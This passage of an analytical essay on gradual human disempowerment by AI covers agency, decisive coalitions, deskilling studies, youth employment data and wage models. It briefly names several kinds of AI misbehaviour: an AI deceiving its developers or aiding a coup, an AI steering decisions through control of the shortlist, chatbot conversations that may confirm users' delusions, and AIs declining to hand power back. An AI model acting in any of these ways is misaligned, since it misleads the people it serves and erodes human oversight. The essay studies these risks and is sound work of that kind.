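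According to Duvenaud, AI should make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but people may lose most of their influence first. Davidson concludes that because the problem develops slowly, much of the work on it can wait. Waiting seems risky for the same reason that Ruth's city should not wait to give tenants a right of review.

### Does the argument assume the failure it predicts?

Davidson's most serious criticism is that the argument may depend on a hidden assumption. If AI systems don't do what people want, it is unsurprising that people lose control. If they do, whoever directs them stays in control, so power becomes concentrated rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that humans losing all control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He sees a coherent middle case, in which AI doesn't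 seek power but serves people imperfectly, but he doubts it would last because people could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem.

Kulveit replies that the answer depends on whom the AI serves. He assumes that an institution's AI will serve the institution, whose interests can differ from those of everyone in it. If a government's AI serves the state, officials may end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If it serves the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't protect the state's people.

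One argument is that people could lose influence even if every AI obeys, because institutions will serve people less well once they no longer need them. This argument holds only if competition has more influence than an institution's leaders over the goals it gives its AI. That is plausible for a firm in a crowded market, which may not survive if it resists competitive pressure. It is less plausible for a superpower, whose leaders can usually give up some growth to stay in control.

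Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises the argument for including only feedback loops that worsen the loss of influence, and for assuming that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organise against AI, others to organise in its defence, and countries to adopt it at very different speeds. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. He therefore disputes the premises that losses spread and become irreversible.

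Jedlička is right that such a smooth decline is unlikely, and the history of industrial conflict supports him. But resistance depends on the bargaining power that people would be losing. A general strike can stop an economy that runs on human labour but would hardly affect one that doesn't, so resistance is likely to achieve much more early on than later.

Matthew Barnett questions whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post (2025), he pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence as industry grew, and that people don't generally regard this as a bad thing. The comparison has a weakness when applied to agency, because an aristocrat who lost his privileges became an ordinary citizen whom others still needed, while people displaced by AI might have no such position. Duvenaud himself expects a good future to involve handing most decisions to AI, provided people would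 approve of the results if asked. This resembles what Sen calls effective freedom, though Pettit would ask whether people could still take the decisions back.

### How this differs from a seizure of power

People could lose control gradually without anyone lying or breaking a law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. A seizure of power, by contrast, needs someone to carry it out, whether an AI that deceives its developers or a small group that uses obedient AI to stage a coup.

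The two dangers therefore need different defences. Tests for deception and stronger computer security help against a planned takeover, but they would do nothing for the workers at the hammer company, where the AI does exactly what it should. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls current technical plans for AI safety necessary but not sufficient. What competitors gain by removing people also has to change, mostly through laws, taxes and international agreements. Gradual disempowerment is also harder to organise against than a coup, because there is no clear group to resist. Opponents would have to object to thousands of separate decisions, many of which they would have made themselves.

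Duvenaud thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually, while the military becomes automated and they lose touch with their government, before a coup or some other fast takeover. Davidson describes how a small elite could end up with extreme power without any takeover, because competition and cultural change have already disempowered everyone else.

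## Is human influence over decisions already shrinking, and how could anyone tell?

If people lose influence through thousands of separate decisions to replace them, no single event will reveal the loss. An office that brings in an AI will usually have figures on cost and speed but probably none on how much say people still have, so anyone who wants to know whether the process has begun must first decide what to measure.

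Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, a mathematician and a policy researcher at RAND, propose counting the groups that can settle a decision (*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, 2026). Their model builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

### Who can settle a decision?

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

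To see how these measures work, suppose five people in Ruth's city allocate vacant flats by majority vote. Any three of them can decide an allocation, so there are (5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 10 minimal coalitions. Groups of four or five can also decide, but they aren't minimal because they would still have a majority after losing a member.

Now the city gives two of the five seats to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one consists entirely of people. Six contain two people and an AI, and three contain one person and both AIs. People still hold most of the seats, but all three must now agree to decide anything without an AI's vote. If both AIs run on the same model and always vote alike, one person who sides with them can outvote the other two.

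| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions. The third eliminates only one, but it matters most, because from then on the AIs can make every decision without the people, who can no longer make any on their own. Moon and Boudreaux want to track coalitions over time partly to catch changes like this, where one more small step has a much larger effect than the last.

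The city could instead remove two members and leave their seats empty. Two votes would then be a majority, and the three remaining people would form three minimal coalitions of two. All of these would be human, so a measure of AI's share would show nothing wrong. But the smallest group that can decide would shrink from three people to two, and two people would lose their votes. Moon and Boudreaux call this route "human disenfranchisement" and the route in which AIs take seats "AI enfranchisement".

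In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. On the housing committee, this would happen if one AI made every allocation and the other members could only advise it. The number of coalitions isn't enough to identify this state, because a committee that required unanimity would also have just one minimal coalition, made up of all five members, and each of them could block anything. The coalition's size and membership distinguish the two cases.

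Even if we know which members are AIs, we can't tell from that alone whose wishes their votes reflect. If the mayor writes the instructions for both AI members, the mayor has in effect gained two votes, though they would count as AI votes.

### How an AI could decide without voting

The third route in the model is agenda control, which doesn't require an AI on the committee. Suppose all five members are people again and must choose among ten plans for an empty site. An AI reads the plans and forwards two to the committee. Any three members can still decide the result of the vote, so a count of votes or coalitions shows no change.

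Before the AI cut the list from ten plans to two, any three members who agreed had the majority they needed to choose any of the ten. Now they can choose only one of the two that remain. A majority could also have settled any of the 45 possible comparisons between two plans, but now it can settle only the one the AI picked.

Whoever picks the two finalists, and knows how the members would vote, can secure any plan that would beat at least one other. Suppose the AI favours a car park, which most members like less than every other plan except a waste depot. If it shortlists the car park and the depot, the committee will choose the car park, perhaps unanimously. The AI can also change the outcome without having a preference of its own. If it ranks plans by cost, it may drop an expensive playground that all five members would have chosen, and they can't object because they never saw the plan.

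Human officials draw up shortlists too, and a committee that had to study every plan might never finish. The committee's influence depends on whether its members could add an option and whether they would know that one was missing. The city could check by keeping the full list, sometimes giving the committee all ten plans, and counting how often it picks one that the AI would have cut. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux says people are no longer in charge once AI has shaped all the options they see.

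The model sets out what to measure, but nobody has yet used it to measure a whole society. Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted metrics exist for this kind of loss. Most of the evidence so far is about individuals.

### Do people hand personal decisions to AI?

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated how far each one could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared these ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

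Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a user's delusion, for example, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

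A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. The researchers point out that doctors have the same kind of potential, because they know more than their patients and control the prescriptions. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

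In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the study also found that the share with moderate or severe potential for these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward more personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But users who rate conversations aren't typical, and they may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may send fewer ratings about those, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't settle on a cause.

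Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with this potential, though less often where they had clearly come to regret an action. Satisfaction at the time is therefore a poor measure of agency, as it is for Ruth, and companies that train their models to win approval have a bad incentive. The researchers tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged disempowering answers nor reliably discouraged them.

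Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which might prefer reassuring results, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts worrying outcomes. The rates are for Claude only and could be very different for a chatbot built for companionship.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce agency. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, and people with satellite navigation can go to more places than sailors could. The loss matters when people need the skill to judge an AI's work or to manage without the AI.

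The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Nineteen experienced doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

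Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, worries that the patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate, since doctors found adenomas more often in men. But there may be other differences that nobody recorded. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.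 After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and his co-authors, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention without losing any skill. But three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a small lasting loss. Neither study shows what happens to doctors who rely on AI for many years.

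Long reliance on ordinary software gives some reason to worry. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. The same article reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work.

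AI help can also affect people's persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment in which 85 people had an AI assistant and 83 did not. After the researchers took the assistant away, the people who had used it solved 76% of the last three problems on average, compared with 89% for the others, and they skipped more problems. Experiments with maths problems had shown the same pattern. However, people may have done worse only because they were annoyed at losing the AI, and a drop measured immediately afterwards is weak evidence of how well they would read a month later.

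### What do people gain?

AI often makes people better at a task while they are using it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. Zhou's hospital found no significant improvement in a three-month trial and stopped using its system.

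The evidence is stronger for breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%.

Finding more cancers mainly improves patients' welfare, but other benefits of AI clearly increase people's agency. Boudreaux told RAND that AI lets him write apps and build simulations, which he never expected to be able to do, and that in many ways his agency has grown. To protect that agency, he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

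One result in Sánchez's review shows how people could lose a role without losing any skill. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Real patients are harder to diagnose than written cases, but a hospital manager might still conclude from these figures that GPT-4 does better without the doctors.

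Sánchez judges the evidence of harm to be much weaker than the evidence of benefit in narrow detection tasks, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs that can't rule out other explanations. This seems right for skill loss in general, but weak evidence doesn't show that the losses are small, since few researchers have followed the same people long enough to find out.

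### Why evidence about individuals doesn't settle the matter for societies

These studies measure whether people can do a task or think for themselves, not whether anyone acts on their decisions, so Ruth would do well in most of them.

Gains for individuals can also add up to a loss for the group. Suppose each housing officer in the city makes better decisions with an AI's advice, but they all use the same model, and it rarely suggests letting two families swap flats. Swaps would then almost disappear as an option in the city. Conversely, a society can lose many individual skills and keep its collective agency, as it did with navigation by the stars.

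*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a public consultation that checks everyone's identity to prevent fake comments. Officials have long treated a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once most people use AI to write their comments, that sign is no longer reliable, and officials may misread what the public wants even though every comment is genuine. Studying individual commenters would not reveal the problem, because each would be expressing a view more clearly than before.

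The evidence can't yet show whether human influence is shrinking across whole societies. Some people have clearly let AI make personal choices that they later regretted, and some skills probably weaken while people rely on AI, at least for a time. Institutions have hardly any records of who could settle which decisions before AI arrived, so there is little to compare the present with.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on the labour market. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. It also notes that layers of safeguards, the usual defence against accidents and misuse, may help less with systemic risks.

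Collecting data early is fairly safe because it commits nobody to a policy. It is also hard to do later. The Polish researchers could check whether detection had fallen only because they had results from before the AI was introduced.

### What could an organisation measure?

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. An ordinary office could record all three, but interpreting the figures takes care.

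The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 housing recommendations a year, 100 of them bad, and officers override 80 of the bad ones. A few years later, they override only 16 bad ones out of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 1.6%. If the AI now makes only 20 bad recommendations, officers still catch 80% of them, but if it still makes 100, they catch only 16%.

The office can tell these cases apart only if it knows how many mistakes there were. It could mix practice files containing deliberate errors into the officers' work and count how many they catch. The office would still need this test if it trained staff to be wary of AI. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

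The time people have for each decision is simpler to measure. An officer who has to approve 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Even if she has full authority to override the AI, she can't use that authority when reading a file takes twenty minutes.

The range of decisions an AI handles matters because its authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In small steps, an office might use AI first to check that forms are complete, then to rank applicants, then to write to rejected applicants, and finally to judge appeals against the AI's own decisions.

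Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to include similar measurements in the tests for new AI models. Existing tests cover what a model can do and whether it is safe, but not whether using it reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions or filters the options they see. Boudreaux is working on "agency audits" to fill this gap. Auditing the model alone would not be enough, because the same AI could draft letters for an officer in one city and decide who gets a flat in the next.

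They also suggest that governments consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule would depend on its wording. On the five-member committee, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI seats, and the two AIs and one person could then outvote the other two people. Requiring people to be a majority of every decisive coalition would allow only one AI seat. Neither rule would stop an AI from choosing the shortlist or make the human members read the files.

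### Could people take the work back?

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might fail to regain lost influence: AIs in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions could be very expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and records needed to do so.

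The most direct test is to switch the AI off for a while. Ruth's housing department could do this for one week each year and record how many cases its officers finish, how many of their decisions a later review overturns, and how many officers have ever done the job unaided. A written plan for returning to human decisions is much weaker evidence. The accountants' employer might well have had such a plan, but nobody would have known that the staff had forgotten the work until they tried to do it.

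The drill should also check who has the authority to switch the AI off. If the department needs its supplier's permission, or can't get the tenants' records out of the supplier's system, skilled officers won't be enough. Someone should also work out what a permanent return would cost, because a department might manage for a week by postponing repairs and inspections, but not for a year.

Even a good result would show only that one department could recover while everything around it kept running. The department might pass by bringing back retired officers or borrowing staff from the next city. If every city had to take the work back in the same month, for example because they all used a model that turned out to have a serious fault, there might not be enough trained people. The number of trained people will depend largely on whether employers still pay beginners to learn the job.

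## Would human work still be needed and paid?

Employers in several countries have been hiring fewer beginners for work that AI does well. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and hiring figures can't show what would happen if AI became far more capable.

### The employment figures so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for about 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that in the less exposed occupations.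 This gap was 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

The firms mostly did this without dismissals. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, in exposed occupations as well as others. But the number of workers under 26 still shrinks if firms stop replacing those who turn 26. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

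Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed high interest rates for the original finding. The new data count against that explanation. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap. Education is harder to rule out, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, which is only weak evidence of any difference. Something other than AI may have hurt recent graduates in general, or AI may hurt graduates most because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that some of the trends began before ChatGPT and that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and they do not claim that AI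 caused the gap.

In France, *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in exposed occupations. Since late 2022, it has fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 8% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Employers don't seem to have switched to temporary staff, since young people's hiring on all types of contract fell by 22% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in physical ones, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*.

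However, young people in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often, compared with 6% less often in the least exposed occupations. A firm that loses fewer people needs fewer recruits to stay the same size, so the hiring figures alone exaggerate the loss of jobs. Firms that used AI intensively had no significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. The researchers measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so they can't tell whether AI caused the gap.

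The 8% fall in the least exposed occupations also suggests that something other than AI explains at least part of the French decline. Alliancy mentions Danish research that found employers reorganising tasks but no detectable average fall in earnings or hours.

Job losses are more likely to be found in customer service, because chatbots now handle many of the questions that workers answer. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses the American payroll data to show that employment fell among young customer service workers but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones. It adds that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

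These studies help show who feels the first effects of AI, and they make it hard to believe that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They provide much less evidence about the total effect of even today's AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, explains that too little time has passed and that firms still use AI only modestly. Experienced workers may be doing well because AI can't yet do their work, and payroll records from 2026 can't show what they would earn if far stronger AI could. We have only economic theory to address that question, but it does clarify what the answer depends on.

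### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or 20 garden plans in an hour, and Ruth can manage only one of either. Each garden plan the system draws up means five fewer contracts. If Ruth supplies a plan in exchange for three contracts, both sides gain, because the owner of the AI gives up three contracts rather than five, and Ruth gets three for an hour in which she could have drafted one.

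Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that even then, the AI could find it useful to trade with people, because its time is limited and doing one task means giving up another.

Now suppose the AI system costs $2 an hour to run. A contract then costs two cents, and Ruth's plan is worth at most five contracts, so she can't earn more than ten cents an hour. If the running cost falls to 20 cents an hour, her plan is still worth up to five contracts and her comparative advantage is unchanged, but she can't earn more than one cent an hour.

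Ruth's comparative advantage is therefore in designing gardens, but she may not be able to live on the pay. Ten cents might be enough if AI made everything else equally cheap, but not if food and housing stayed expensive because land was scarce. And if explaining the job to Ruth takes more than ten cents' worth of somebody's time, nobody will hire her.

### What can a person charge if AI charges $2?

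Most workers are better placed than Ruth is in this example. Suppose AI can do for $2 what a worker does in an hour. The invented figures below show the most a customer would pay her for that hour in different circumstances.

| Situation | Highest price for her hour |
|---|---|
| The AI's work is just as good | $2 |
| Someone paid $30 an hour must spend 20 minutes checking the AI's work, but hers needs no check | $12 |
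| The AI has a 1% chance of making a $1,000 mistake, and she has a 0.2% chance | $10 |
| The customer will pay $15 extra to deal with a person | $17 |
| Other users bid the price of the same computing time up to $30 | $30 |
| The law requires a person to do the work | The AI's price sets no limit |

These are ceilings, and she may well earn less if many other people want the same work. If she needs $15 an hour to live on, only the last three situations could support her. Her ceiling also falls when the AI improves. If the AI's risk of a mistake drops to match hers, the $10 ceiling becomes $2, even though she is still just as good at the job.

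### Restrepo's argument that nobody would miss us

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, applies this kind of ceiling to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He then asks which work the economy needs to grow. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of this work or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods, growing food and doing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

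AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work the economy can't keep growing without. If only people could produce energy, for instance, the number of people would limit the economy, and the value of their work would rise until any machine that could do it was worth its cost. People might still do this work alongside the machines. They might also be the only ones doing some supplementary work, because it pays too little to justify the computing power.

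The wage for work that AI also does then settles at

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

If replacing an hour of a surveyor's work takes 1,000 units of compute and a unit is worth two cents, she earns $20 an hour. Employers won't pay more because they could use the machine instead, and competition between them stops the wage from falling much lower. Restrepo's ceiling also applies to supplementary work that only people do, where wages are below the ceiling because otherwise it would be profitable to automate the work.

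Wages stop growing but output doesn't, so labour's share of income shrinks. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all human work. When the economy also has 100 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 units 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹. Replacing eight billion brains would then take 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, and computing power would have to grow about a billionfold, to 10³⁰, before labour's share fell below 1%. He also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

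Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, their total pay can't be less than what they could produce on their own. Many individuals could still lose, since the argument covers only the total. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would need land and would have to outbid data centres for it.

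Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from working with machines. Wages have historically fallen in jobs where automation took over the most expert part of the work. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

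Even if Restrepo is right about pay, people in the economy he describes would lose most of their relevance. He says that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world of advanced AI nobody would miss us. If labour's share were 1%, a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by only about 1%, so people would have very little bargaining power at work and less political leverage too.

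### Four paths for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a huge number of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can take on harder tasks.

Automating a task pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of work only people can do, but it also pushes them down by sending displaced workers to compete for the remaining tasks. Further investment in machines then raises wages, because it makes human work scarcer relative to machines, and so more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

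| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, and some always remain | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
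| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks soon, but many hard ones remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse while people are still needed for some tasks. Once there are more workers than those tasks need, some have to compete directly with machines, which lowers everyone's pay. In the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18% a year after the collapse, even though workers do badly.

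This seems to contradict Restrepo mostly because the two models have different starting points. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 61% of tasks. With their figures, the wage after full automation is almost two-thirds below the starting wage, but equals what people would earn if no task had ever been automated. So wages could end up no lower than in a world without machines, as Restrepo argues, and still be far below today's.

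Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers eventually lose their advantage over machines. But if AI also speeds up research, productivity may grow so fast that wages rise again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't model them together, so their scenarios are more useful for understanding what wages depend on than for predicting them.

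Encouraging employment figures are also poor evidence about stronger AI. In the model's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so for several years an economist with perfect data might see nothing wrong. The speed of automation matters for individual workers too. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a worker's wage, especially when it affects the last task she could have moved to.

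### Which human work might last?

A task can pay extremely well when other work can't proceed without it. If AI designs a thousand new drugs but only people can run the trials, a good trial manager could demand a very high wage. That wage is also a strong incentive to automate her job, so in Restrepo's model it is temporary unless AI can't do the task at any affordable cost. Automation could take a long time to become affordable. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, in some jobs computer-vision systems can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

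Legal responsibility also gives people work, because a court can punish a surgeon or strike off an accountant, and a client may want somebody to sue. But a company or an insurer can also pay damages, and neither needs to employ a person for each decision. The law therefore protects jobs only if it requires a human being. Even then, that person may be paid to sign whatever the AI produces and have hardly any influence, like the housing officer with two minutes per file.

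### Checking what AI produces

The most widely discussed job for people is checking AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this will become the main limit on economic growth. Computing keeps making it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which are much harder to expand. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first because users can judge the results in seconds. Judging an AI's plan for a bridge or a ten-year investment takes far longer, so people who can do it reliably should be well paid.

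That would be good news for experts, but Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to erode. One reason is what they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work for years, so if AI does that work, nobody gains the experience needed to replace today's checkers. The American payroll figures are consistent with this, since the jobs that have shrunk are beginners' jobs in which AI does the task itself. The figures don't yet show a shortage of experts, which would take many years to appear.

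Experts also help replace themselves. When a senior engineer corrects an AI's design and explains the mistake, her employer can use the correction to train the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". She may still have good reason to take part, because the pay is good and somebody else will do it if she refuses.

Firms may also decide not to have people check AI's work. Suppose AI writes a safety report for $2, and an expert's check costs $60. Skipping the check exposes the firm to expected losses of $20 and the public to another $200. The check is worth its cost to society, but the firm saves $40 by skipping it. If the firm were liable for the full $220, it would save money by paying for the check, and Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules like this. They warn against using a second AI as the checker, because it may have the same blind spots as the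 first and give people false confidence.

The argument is strongest for work whose results take years to appear. It is weaker where software can do the checking, as with a formal mathematical proof, although someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem matches what people meant. It also depends on human judgment staying better than AI's at something important. If AI became better than people at both designing and judging bridges, people might still pay human inspectors as a precaution against depending entirely on machines, even though the inspectors would no longer add much accuracy.

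### Would people pay for a human?

Some customers will want a person even when a machine is better. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators pay to see them struggle, so a faster machine would be no substitute. Restrepo doubts this preference extends very far. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and performs as well as the best in the world, and asks who would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

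He is probably right about the child, because parents want a cure more than a conversation with the doctor. It is much less clear that he is right about a wedding singer, a football coach or a priest. This matters a great deal for his conclusions. If people always spent 10% of their income on services they would accept only from other people, spending on those services would grow as fast as the economy, and labour's share could never fall below 10%, however cheap AI became.

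A society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages rising even after machines can do every job. But reserving them may be hard to maintain. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, defendants would have a strong case for being tried by a machine. And if robots became hard to tell from people, customers who wanted a human might not know whether they were getting one. Holding back automation more generally would also protect wages, but in the model the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have produced.

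A preference for human service supports workers only if the people who have it can pay. If most income went to a few owners of computing power, many singers, coaches and carers would be working for the same few very rich customers. A singer with ten thousand customers can offend one and still earn a living, but a singer with a single patron is more like the courtiers of Pettit's oil-rich ruler, who do well as long as they please him. Singers could have thousands of customers only if ordinary people had money to spend, and if the economy paid little for ordinary people's work, most of that money would have to come from somewhere else.

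## Would an income without work leave people free or dependent?

The obvious source of an income without work is the machines' output. Suppose a country produces 100 per head, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but labour's share falls to 10%, so workers receive 20 and owners 180. Restoring the workers' old income would take a transfer of 40, which is a fifth of output, or about 22% of the owners' income. The owners would still keep 140, up from 40 before AI.

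This result depends heavily on growth. If output had stayed at 100, workers would earn 10 and would need a transfer of 50, half of output. Restoring their old share of output would cost far more than restoring their old income, since 60% of 200 is 120. Still, rich countries already spend around a fifth of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so another fifth would be a heavy but not unimaginable burden.

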